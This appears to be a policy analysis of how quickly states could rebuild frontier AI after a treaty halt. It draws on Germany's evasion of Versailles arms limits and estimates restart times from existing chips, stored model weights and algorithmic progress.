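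Burns and Urquidi's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the US government's arms control agency, concludes that Germany gained less in these years from its evasions than from legal sources of strength, such as selective recruitment, good command and discipline, which no inspector could have objected to.

Seeckt replaced the General Staff with the Truppenamt, or troop office, which handled operations, organization, intelligence and training. The Allies called it an evasion, but Harold Gordon, a historian of the German army quoted by Burns and Urquidi, thinks it was legal and necessary, presumably because an army of any size needs somebody to plan. By 1930 the office was poorly disguised, and British intelligence found a section called "Generalstab" (General Staff) in the defence ministry's telephone directory.

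Civil aviation helped the army keep its pilots. From 1924, a company that the defence ministry supported set up ten flying schools where officers could practise. A training school affiliated with the airline Lufthansa apparently also taught some military pilots. Gliding, which the treaty did not ban, gave many young Germans their first experience of flight.

German pilots could train in fighters only abroad. Seeckt's officers had been negotiating with the Soviet army since about 1921. From the mid-1920s, Germany ran a secret airfield at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, where about 120 fighter pilots had trained by 1933. The two armies also ran a tank school at Kazan. In return, the Soviet Union received technical expertise, money and new weapons technology, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*.

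German firms maintained their design skills by working in other countries. In 1922 the arms maker Krupp moved its submarine designers from Kiel to a Dutch front company it had set up. A 750-ton boat built at Cadiz in Spain became the model for the German submarines U-25 and U-26, and 250-ton boats built in Finland were the prototypes for U-1 to U-24. Krupp developed artillery at the Bofors works in Sweden, and the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach had branches in Sweden, Switzerland and Denmark. German officials claimed that none of this broke the treaty because it happened abroad. Burns and Urquidi accept that private firms may have been able to get around the limits legally by producing banned weapons abroad.

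Not all of these projects succeeded. A joint gas factory in the Soviet Union closed in 1925, and the large German chemical firms, apparently worried about their foreign business, refused to help. By 1931, officials in the Truppenamt doubted whether the work on gas was worth continuing.

### Open rearmament, 1933 to 1936

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and for most of that year the army grew only slightly, partly under a plan from the previous government. In October Germany left the League of Nations and the Geneva disarmament conference. Late in the year Hitler ordered the army to expand to 300,000 men in 21 divisions. Burns and Urquidi give two sets of estimates of the army's size.

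| Date | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1933 | 102,000 | 130,000 |
| Late 1933 | 110,000 | 160,000 |
| April 1934 | 170,000 | 215,000 |
| Late 1934 | 240,000 | 290,000 |

Hitler did not announce Germany's rearmament until March 1935. Germany recovered the Saar, a coal region under League of Nations administration, on 1 March, and he seems to have feared that France would occupy it if he broke the treaty too openly before then. On 9 March he declared that Germany had an air force. A week later he brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. In June Britain signed a naval agreement that accepted German submarines, and in March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland.

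The secret work provided the instructors, ideas about mobile warfare and first designs for this expansion. Submarine construction could begin in 1935 because the prototypes already existed. Krupp delivered five tanks in August 1933 and another hundred in 1934, after Krupp and two other firms had spent several years designing them.

But the secret work had produced very few weapons. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 military aircraft. The aircraft industry was building 30 planes a month in 1933 and 425 a month in 1936, a rate that could have replaced the whole 1931 fleet in five days. Munitions output in 1928 was less than half what 21 divisions would have needed. Even under Hitler the army took about 18 months to reach 300,000 men, because it was short of equipment.

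Germany rearmed mainly by spending more. In April 1933 the government added 116 million marks to a naval budget of 186 million. Earlier governments had not built all that the treaty allowed. The defence at the Nuremberg trials pointed out that the navy had built only three of its eight permitted armoured ships. Without the earlier design work and training, the same spending would probably have taken several more years to produce a modern force.

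### What the Allies knew and what they did

Allied inspectors detected most of the important violations. Burns and Urquidi compared Allied reports with captured German documents and concluded that the inspectors missed many details but no significant evasion between 1923 and 1927. They concede that treaty violators may not leave a written record. Germany's best-kept secret was its work in the Soviet Union, which Britain's *Manchester Guardian* exposed in December 1926. A few days later, the Allies agreed to withdraw the inspection commission.

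After 1927, military attachés and intelligence services did almost as well. A British staff report in January 1930 listed eight kinds of violation. In October 1933, the French general staff put the German army at about 140,000 men, which falls between the two later estimates.

The French government sent London a dossier on German rearmament on 4 August 1933 and asked for comments. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, avoided answering for months, first because he did not want to disturb the disarmament conference and then because the evidence came from secret sources and could not serve as public proof. The British War Office agreed with about 90% of the dossier. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking German rearmament to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France dropped the matter.

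After Hitler announced conscription, the League's Council condemned Germany in April 1935 with no votes against, according to notes to the treaty in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*. Germany rejected the resolution. Two months later, Britain signed the naval agreement.

Britain was reluctant to enforce the limits partly because many of its officials thought the treaty unfair. The attaché in Berlin wrote that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions". The treaty had also presented German disarmament as the first step towards everyone's, and the other powers had not followed. French and British policies undercut each other, because France wanted to compel Germany to comply and Britain wanted to accommodate it. Burns and Urquidi think either approach might have worked if the Allies had followed it consistently.

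Fear of German strength also made action harder. French assessments included the Nazi party's paramilitaries, so Marshal Philippe Pétain told his government in February 1934 that Germany had 840,000 trained men. By 1936 Hitler was exaggerating his forces instead of hiding them, and when German troops entered the Rhineland that year, the French did not realize how much stronger their own forces still were.

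Keiger, who compares Germany after 1919 with Iraq after 1991, puts more weight on detection. He argues that Germany could defy the inspectors because they lacked their own intelligence and verification, and that quarrels among the victors made this worse. This helps explain why the weapons counts were unreliable and why Britain had no evidence in 1933 that it was willing to publish. A commission still at work might have supplied such evidence. But the French and British governments agreed on the main facts, so better detection would probably not have changed the outcome.

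Enforcement sometimes worked. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, and by the autumn Germany had met most of the terms. In 1925 they refused to leave the northern Rhineland as scheduled until Germany dealt with the breaches found in the general inspection. Krupp began demolishing its large gunmaking plants that October, and the last Allied troops left the zone in January 1926. The actual occupation of the Ruhr, however, halted inspections.

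Some historians therefore regard the controls as a success for as long as the Allies backed them. Richard Shuster's *German Disarmament After World War I* (2006) concludes that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten European security. Burns and Urquidi largely agree, and cite research by Berenice Carroll which found that illegal rearmament did not speed up much between the inspectors' departure and 1933. Carroll attributes this to German law, domestic opponents of rearmament and the continuing risk of sanctions, among other things. Tanner, however, thinks the humiliation of having foreign officers inspect German sites at will did more harm in the long run than disarmament did good.

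Of the delays that give a cheat its lead, the time the Allies took to notice was fairly short, but the time they took to decide ran to years. In 1933, France and Britain had the evidence and the stronger armies, but they were still arguing over whether to discuss the dossier. A treaty that capped or removed AI chips could fail in the same way. Inspectors might report a large undeclared training run within days, but the report would change little if the other governments had not already agreed how to respond. Unless the treaty also had measures aimed at research teams, it would leave those teams together, and engineers building permitted models would keep much of the skill they needed for forbidden ones.

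## Civilian chips, data centres and researchers as a base for rebuilding

The German army owned only ten tanks in 1931, so Germany had to manufacture most of its weapons after 1933. A state that broke a ban on training frontier AI could begin with equipment it already had. Most of the chips used to run AI models for customers can also train them, and a treaty that banned training but allowed AI use would leave those chips running. Much of the mobilization base would therefore be ordinary commercial data centres and the people who work in them.

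### The world's stock of AI chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some had not yet been installed, so probably 12 to 16 million were running. The stock had roughly tripled during the year. Epoch AI thought similar growth was likely in 2026, which would put 36 to 48 million in operation by the end of that year.

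The five AI developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the sum of the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was 40 to 50% of the AI compute then running. Companies probably used the rest to rank posts and advertisements, generate images and video, and run smaller developers' models, among other things.

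Epoch AI has not tried to divide the whole stock between training and serving. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it sells.

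A ban would stop much of this research, and companies would presumably use the idle chips to serve paying customers, so the compute devoted to serving would jump soon after the treaty took effect. Customers' fees would also cover the chips' maintenance, so no government would have to pay to maintain its mobilization base.

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies like these. The US government could therefore restart large-scale training by ordering a handful of firms to do it.

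Figures by country are rougher. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* maps 482 clusters with known locations, which are only part of the world's stock, and finds 77.6% of their capacity in the United States and 10.8% in China. Forethought, a research group, uses similar shares for the world before any deal: 80% American, 8% Chinese and 12% for everyone else.

### Converting a commercial data centre

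A large cluster can switch to different work without any construction. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. xAI had used the data centre for its own models, and the chips stayed in place when Anthropic's work replaced xAI's.

To return a commercial cluster to training, a government would first have to move or drop the customers' work. Engineers would then load the training data and software and test the links between servers, because chips in a training run exchange results constantly and one slow link can hold up thousands of chips. For a cluster originally built for training, this might take from a few days to a few weeks, but that is a guess, since nobody has had to do it while racing a rival.

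A cluster built only for serving models would take longer to convert if it has slower links, because engineers would have to install new switches and cables. A government's chips might also be split among incompatible types. Anthropic's fleet, for example, mixes Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and software written for one runs badly or not at all on another.

The training itself would not take long. Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the cap in the MIRI draft. At rated speed, 300,000 H100s would finish a run of that size in about 20 days, and at a third of rated speed in about two months. These chips would be about 2% of those running worldwide at the end of 2025. American companies could divert that many without most customers noticing, but for China they would be closer to a fifth of the national stock.

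A country's total compute overstates what it can put into one training run, because the chips should ideally be in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At a third of its rated speed, it would take about seven months to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. Chinese developers could link several sites, with some loss of speed and reliability.

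All these times are for repeating work that developers already know how to do. Moving beyond the old frontier would also require experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's research compute. Within a few months, a state could probably match the models that existed on the treaty's first day, using a small share of its chips. To surpass them, it would need many more chips for much longer, and customers would start to notice.

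### Replacing data centres that a treaty removed

Construction would take much longer than conversion. OpenAI's campus at Abilene in Texas needs about two years and a few thousand workers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Very large American sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 American projects, found that construction times had shortened by five months.

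The best-known exception is Colossus 1, which xAI reportedly built in 122 days after hearing that it would take 24 months. The investment firm BOND points out that xAI used a former Electrolux factory, so the building already existed. A government in a crisis could also convert existing warehouses and factories, and override planning rules that slow private companies.

Epoch AI assumes by default that the last stage of building a data centre, from finished roof to operation, takes about 150 days, during which builders fit out the interior and install and connect the server racks. Installing servers in a finished building can be faster. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

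Buying chips is the other delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of them takes roughly half a year, assuming working chip factories. The table puts these figures together.

| What the treaty left | Work before training could resume | Likely time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running clusters | Clear customers' jobs, test, load software | Days to weeks |
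| Equipped buildings, chips in storage | Install and connect servers | Weeks to five months |
| Equipped buildings, no chips, factories working | Buy chips, then install them | Six months or more |
| Empty land, factories working | Build everything | One to two years, sometimes longer |

Rivals would also detect a new data centre more easily than a change of use in an existing one. AI data centres give off so much heat that their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. A rival would probably notice a new site many months before anyone could train a model there. Satellite images would not show an existing data centre switching from serving models to training them. Removing existing data centres would therefore give rivals warning of a rebuild as well as delaying it.

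Few countries could rebuild on this scale. Thirty gigawatts, about the most that American AI data centres are likely to need by late 2027, is around 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Smaller countries could still build a few large sites, which might be enough for one dangerous project.

### The people who know how to train models

MIRI researchers estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but a single model can need far fewer. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model lists about 200 authors, while Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. DeepSeek's team drew on years of other people's published work, but a team restarting after a ban could do the same.

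Under the MIRI draft, most of these people could find legal work close to their old jobs, such as running existing models, building narrow systems for medicine or driving, and training small models under inspection. This work would maintain many of the skills that a restart needs, including preparing data and finding faults in large clusters, but nobody would get practice at the largest scale.

Skills fade when nobody practises them. In "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb designers rely on judgment they learn from experienced colleagues. If one generation failed to pass it on, the next would have to reinvent part of the craft. This happened on a small scale in the United States with Fogbank, a secret material in one of its warheads. The country stopped making Fogbank around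 1989, and when it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process and nearly all the experts were gone. Relearning the process delayed the warhead's refurbishment by about a year.

AI skills would probably fade more slowly. Developers keep their code and the logs of past runs, and a junior engineer can learn a lot from a small model. A state that restarted after a ban of three or four years might have lost very little expertise. After twenty years, most of the people who had run the largest clusters would have retired or forgotten the details, though the hardware would also have changed by then.

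Governments have tried to find other work for weapons experts before. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its underpaid scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid weapons specialists to do civilian research. The US Department of Energy also ran programmes, including the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which tried to bring business to the closed towns where many weapons scientists lived.

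The grants seem to have done some good. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for "Russian Scientists and Rogue States" (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. Their answers are weaker evidence than where they went to work.

The attempts to create civilian careers did worse. By the end of 2000 the Nuclear Cities Initiative employed only about 370 people, many of them part-time. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 97 projects in another Energy Department scheme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved had never claimed any weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them to recruit and keep younger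 scientists. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015.

A grant that kept a Soviet weapons scientist at home helped stop the spread of weapons, even if the scientist's institute stayed ready to build bombs. Under a mutual ban, the same kind of grant would preserve the mobilization base. Reducing that base would mean breaking up teams, which is much harder than paying them. AI engineers also have better job prospects than Soviet physicists had in 1992. Most could find work without a grant, probably at the companies that own the data centres.

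### The dry tinder argument

The MIRI draft would restrict chip production, whereas Plan A would let this base grow enormously. A July 2026 Forethought essay compares the result to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then fills its streets with dry tinder. If the deal collapsed, AI systems could improve their own software on far more chips than they would have had without a deal.

The size of the effect follows from two estimates by the AI Futures Project. The first is that the world's compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to the start of 2033, or about 125-fold in total, which Forethought rounds to a hundred. The second is that compute would grow at that pace for one more year and then by about 60% a year for six years. That would multiply it by roughly another 80 by 2040, again close to a hundred.

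The other estimate is that each tenfold rise in compute makes a burst of AI-driven software progress about five times faster. A hundredfold rise is two tenfold steps, so a burst after a collapse in 2033 would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one in 2030. By 2040 compute would have risen by four tenfold steps, making the burst 5⁴ = 625 times faster. A burst that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

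A short delay matters more when the burst is shorter. Suppose one side restarts in secret, and the other takes 20 days to notice and five to decide to follow. If the burst lasts a year, the first side is 7% of the way through when its rival starts, but if it lasts 15 days, the first side finished ten days earlier. A government that expected a 15-day burst would be tempted to restart on suspicion, because it would lose if it waited for evidence.

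As compute spreads during the 2030s, Forethought expects a growing number of companies and countries to have enough for a dangerously fast burst of AI development of their own. They could also use published methods that regulators had banned them from using.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a deal. If it were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster collapse could hardly make things worse. If the risk of extinction were only 10%, and compute shortages would otherwise have prevented any sudden burst, Plan A could create a new danger.

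One objection is that some research takes a fixed time however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week, researchers must wait that long before they can plan the next one. Suppose such steps make up some share of the original year, and extra compute speeds up only the rest.

| Share of the year that compute cannot shorten | Burst in 2030 | Burst in 2033 | Burst in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
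| None | 365 days | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 2% | 365 days | 22 days | 8 days |
| 10% | 365 days | 50 days | 37 days |

If adding compute can't shorten even a small share of the burst, the figure of 600 is far too high. With a share of 10%, ten thousand times as much compute would speed up the burst only about tenfold. The AI Futures Project's rule allows for some waste, since ten times the compute gives only five times the speed, but it sets no minimum on how long the burst takes. AI researchers might find ways around some of the delays, though probably not all of them at once.

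The objection does less to weaken the worry about stability. With a fixed share of 10%, the burst in 2040 would last 37 days, and the cheater would be two-thirds of the way through it when a rival started 25 days late. That is still a much worse position for the rival than being 7% behind. The AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which would have to work within the same few weeks.

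If governments instead froze the number of chips and relied on better software, as Forethought tentatively prefers, a collapse would be slower because less compute would be available. Forethought also argues that a freeze would make it easier to change course, since governments could add chips later, whereas if they built first they would have to destroy data centres worth a large part of their economies.

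The freeze could also make AI reasoning harder to check, because progress through software alone would favour smaller models that reason in internal numbers, sometimes called neuralese, which people cannot read. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable words. To keep the new software from helping covert projects, Forethought suggests tighter security and methods that work only at very large scale or on special hardware.

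A reader commenting on Forethought's essay thought that software would be much harder to govern than chips. Inspectors can count chips, but two governments would have to agree on which research was dangerous, and somebody might discover a method that needed far less compute than anyone had planned for. The essay reaches no firm conclusion, and its author suspects that the AI Futures Project is also unsure.

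A freeze would stop the base from growing but would not shrink it. If governments froze the stock at the 200 million H100-equivalents that Plan A assumes for the start of 2029, a cluster of 300,000 would be 0.15% of the total. Either government could still get enough chips for a forbidden run just by deciding to use some of those serving its own customers.

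## How algorithms and stored models shorten the time to rebuild

Finding the chips is only the start of a rebuild. If a government took each step in order, the time it needed would be

rebuilding time = chips and sites + experiments + training run + post-training

Experiments are smaller runs in which engineers compare data, settings and methods before they commit a large cluster to one combination. Post-training here includes the testing needed to rely on a new model safely. A government in a hurry would overlap some of these steps, so the sum of their times is an upper limit. For companies, getting chips and sites has become a bigger part of the total. Epoch AI notes that developers once needed only to rent a small amount of compute but now have to buy chips in bulk. A treaty that left data centres running would cut the time for chips and sites to days or weeks, and the other three steps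 would then determine how much warning a rival got.

### How fast the training run shrinks

Suppose a state trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, about twice what Grok 4 took, on 500,000 H100-equivalents. Together, the chips are rated at about 4.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If the run gets 40% of that speed, it takes a little over 58 days.

Algorithmic progress shortens the run by reducing the compute needed to reach the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, lists three well-known estimates that put this reduction at roughly threefold or fourfold a year. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At threefold a year, the compute needed would fall 81-fold in four years, to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the same cluster would finish in about 17 hours.

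More recent estimates are higher and very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only how fast developers cut the compute needed to match a capability already reached, which is the case closest to rebuilding. At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year from better algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed. The table applies some of these rates to the 58-day run.

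| Yearly fall in compute needed | Run after one year | Run after four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold | 37 days | 9 days |
| 2-fold | 29 days | 4 days |
| 3-fold | 20 days | 17 hours |
| 10-fold | 6 days | 8 minutes |
| 50-fold | 28 hours | Under a second |

The fastest rates of algorithmic progress can't hold for four years, because a frontier model would then train in eight minutes, which is hard to believe, or in under a second, which is absurd. They could hold for one year, though, and a tenfold annual rate would cut the training run from two months to less than a week.

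Better methods also reduce the number of chips a state needs. If methods become three times as efficient each year, about 6,200 H100-equivalents could match after four years what 500,000 had done in the same 58 days. A hidden stock too small to matter when governments signed the treaty could then be large enough for a rebuild. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that they would have to keep lowering any cap on training, and that small unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the model in the example would fit under the MIRI draft's training cap after three years. A year later, 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could train it in about six months. At threefold a year, the model would take more than six years to fit under the cap.

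Researchers measured all these rates while the industry was growing quickly, and a treaty would change that. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet their designs are not that different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data. Some came from methods that help more as runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though that is about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

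If growth in compute caused much of the measured progress, a cap on training would slow algorithmic progress as well as hardware. The rate under a well-enforced treaty might be nearer to 1.6-fold than tenfold. A covert project with a few thousand chips would also gain less from methods that work best at large scale. But a state that restarted openly with 500,000 chips would get the full benefit of those methods at once. It would also have its curated training data, which it could store as easily as weights.

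### Work outside the final run

The final training run is only part of the work, as OpenAI's heavy use of compute for experiments showed. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count all compute used to make models more capable as capabilities research. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, data generation and filtering, training, and the company's own use of AI for any of these. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers.

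Work before and after the training run would keep the rebuild time from falling as fast as the run time. Suppose, for illustration, that a state needs 14 days to clear its chips, 60 for experiments, 58 for the run and 45 for post-training, a total of 177 days. Four years of threefold annual progress would shorten the run 81-fold, to less than a day, but the rebuild would still take about 120 days, roughly a third less. Better methods would speed up some experiments too, but people or AI systems would still have to interpret the results and decide what to try next.

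A state that had kept its records could skip most of the experiments if it only wanted to repeat an old recipe. In the same example, it would need about 60 days, three-quarters of them for post-training. Post-training has become more important. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

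### Stored weights, distillation and open-weight models

A state that kept the weights of its best model could return to the old frontier without training anything. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 13 minutes. Loading the model onto chips that are already running might take hours. The old frontier would therefore always remain within reach under the MIRI draft. A stricter treaty could require states to delete their best models, but a state that hid one copy could still restore its model.

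Stored weights would also help a state go beyond the old frontier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call it plausible that existing pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could fully automate AI research. If they are right, a government with stored weights could skip pre-training, usually the largest single run. A state that broke the MIRI draft's cap on post-training could do a thousand times the permitted amount on the 500,000 chips in under six days.

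Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is a way to recover a lost capability with less compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, the 58-day run would take less than two days. The ratio may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger and do far more. Distillation also mainly copies what the first model can already do. But a rebuilding state would not need the first model's weights, because it could use a stored archive of the model's answers or query a copy that a company still offered to customers.

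Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models limit how far any rollback could go, because no government could find and delete every copy. According to a September 2026 essay on AI breakout time, the best of them are six to eight months behind the leading closed models. Deleting every closed model would therefore set the world back by somewhat more than half a year of development. A state might make up the loss faster than the industry first made that progress, because its engineers would know which approaches had worked.

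The size of that gap depends on when governments sign. A rollback could go deeper if open-weight models fell further behind. If a developer published the weights of a frontier model, deleting the others would achieve almost nothing.

### AI systems that do research

AI models increasingly store their developers' skills, whereas bomb designers' skills could be lost when they retired. A model that can write training code, find faults in a cluster and suggest the next experiment preserves part of what its developers knew, and a state can run thousands of copies of it.

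Nobody knows how large that part is yet. According to Epoch AI, people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI is making them more productive, though it measures code, not research. Amodei, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), says AI companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and to make calculations on their chips more efficient, but that no model can yet build its own successor unaided. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) goes further, saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

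A long treaty would therefore reduce the number of people with frontier experience, but not the number of stored models with frontier knowledge. A stored model could explain how to run a very large cluster when few engineers remembered, though people would have to judge whether its advice was sound and up to date. Even so, breaking up research teams would delay a rebuild less than it would have before models could do this work.

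### Setting the cap by breakout time

Most proposals for a halt fix a cap on compute or capability. The September 2026 essay starts instead from warning time, an idea taken from the Iran deal's one-year target. It proposes setting the cap so that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Dangerous AI here means a system that can improve itself without human help (recursive self-improvement) or one that enables biological attacks on people.

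The essay's goal is to be confident of at least one year, which it suggests slow institutions need to react. The other years are a margin for error. A treaty that aimed for three years and got one would still give institutions that time, while a treaty that aimed for one might get four months.

The cap would also change. If someone leaked a method that improved efficiency by 20%, the treaty's managers might order the most capable permitted model destroyed and fall back to the one before it. If someone published a powerful open-weight model, they might reduce the number of chips any one organization could hold. Chips and models are partly interchangeable, because a weaker permitted model with twice as many chips could give the same breakout time.

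Warning time is the right thing to aim for, since it's what a rival needs, but the essay's own figures show that two to three years would be hard to reach. Its author thinks self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace. Deleting every closed model would add the six to eight months by which open-weight models trail. The total is 18 to 32 months, which only partly overlaps with the target. Limits on chips would have to make up the difference, and they would need to be severe in a world with millions of chips in commercial use.

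Breakout time would also be hard to measure. Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium, but there is no agreed scale for how far a model is from being dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Larsen and colleagues support trying this but warn that developers could manipulate the number. For example, a highly capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. They think auditors would catch a trick that crude but might struggle with subtler ones.

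Lowering the cap when methods leak would deal only with leaks that everyone could see. A limit on training would give developers a reason to keep finding better methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and warn that a company breaking the limit could catch up very quickly, perhaps nearly to where it would have been without the limit. A government that kept such methods secret would shorten its own breakout time while the official estimate stayed the same. To prevent this, the treaty would have to restrict the research itself, as the MIRI draft does.

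Readers of Plan A have argued over whether to go further and restrict what researchers may tell each other. One noted that the United States has limited publication on military radar since the Second World War, and expected that without similar limits on AI research, open work would find a method that made modest hardware dangerous. Another replied that if only the US and Chinese governments had an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other knowing. Secrecy would keep the method from most of the world but would make a race between the two governments easier to start.

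### Whether the last steps are the fastest

The essay also argues that progress speeds up as AI gets closer to the dangerous level, because each new model helps to build the next. Going from 80% to 100% of the way would then take less time than going from 60% to 80%, so a cap set just below the dangerous level would give much less warning than it seems to.

Suppose, hypothetically, that going from 40% to 60% takes twelve months, from 60% to 80% takes eight, and from 80% to 100% takes a little over five. A cap at 40% would then give about 25 months of warning, but a planner who assumed that every step takes as long as the first would expect 36. Under a cap at 80%, the same planner would expect twelve months of warning and get a little over five.

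According to the essay, this differs from uranium, where every pound takes the same work to enrich. But most of the work on each pound comes early, as Iran's 60% uranium showed, so the two cases are more alike than the essay suggests.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems that improve their own software would speed up with each round. Ho explains that this depends on the returns to software research, which measure how much progress extra research effort produces. The process accelerates if the returns are above 1 and dies out if they are below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides. Ho thinks some of these estimates are based on software progress that is too slow, and correcting this would make an acceleration more likely. But they also leave out methods that need more compute to be useful, and including those would make it less likely.

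*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests a slower ending. It models how the length of task that AI can complete depends on compute, and finds that slower compute growth could delay AI that reliably finishes month-long tasks by seven years compared with the simple trend. But the model assumes that better software alone can't set off an explosion, so it isn't evidence against one. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, listed by Epoch AI, gives a more independent reason for doubt. Even after AI did all the research, the need to divide work among millions of automated researchers, coordinate it and combine the results could hold progress back.

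The claim is plausible for a developer with plenty of chips, and weaker for one whose experiments are short of compute. A treaty that also limited chips would make the last steps longer and probably easier to predict. The early part of a rebuild would be fast because stored weights and old recipes would take a state back to the former frontier almost immediately. If negotiators overestimated the speed of the last steps, they would give up some useful AI, but if they underestimated it, they might get no usable warning.

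### What a six-week delay changed

Anthropic's recent delay of a training run is a small example of how little such a postponement can matter. On 30 November, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) reproduces the main passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

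A day later the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one run and did not stop its other research. Lifland, who reported the figure, thought the model behind it slightly underestimated the effect.

If methods improve tenfold a year, six weeks of research cut the compute a run needs by about 23%. If the 58-day run starts six weeks late, it therefore takes about two weeks less and finishes only four weeks late. During those four weeks, researchers work with the previous model. If the new model would have made them 10% faster (an invented figure), they lose about three days of progress.

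The same reasoning applies to waiting periods, in which a company delays using each new model in its own research for a fixed time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. A 14-day wait still sets superintelligence back far more than a single six-week delay would, because it applies to every model along the way.

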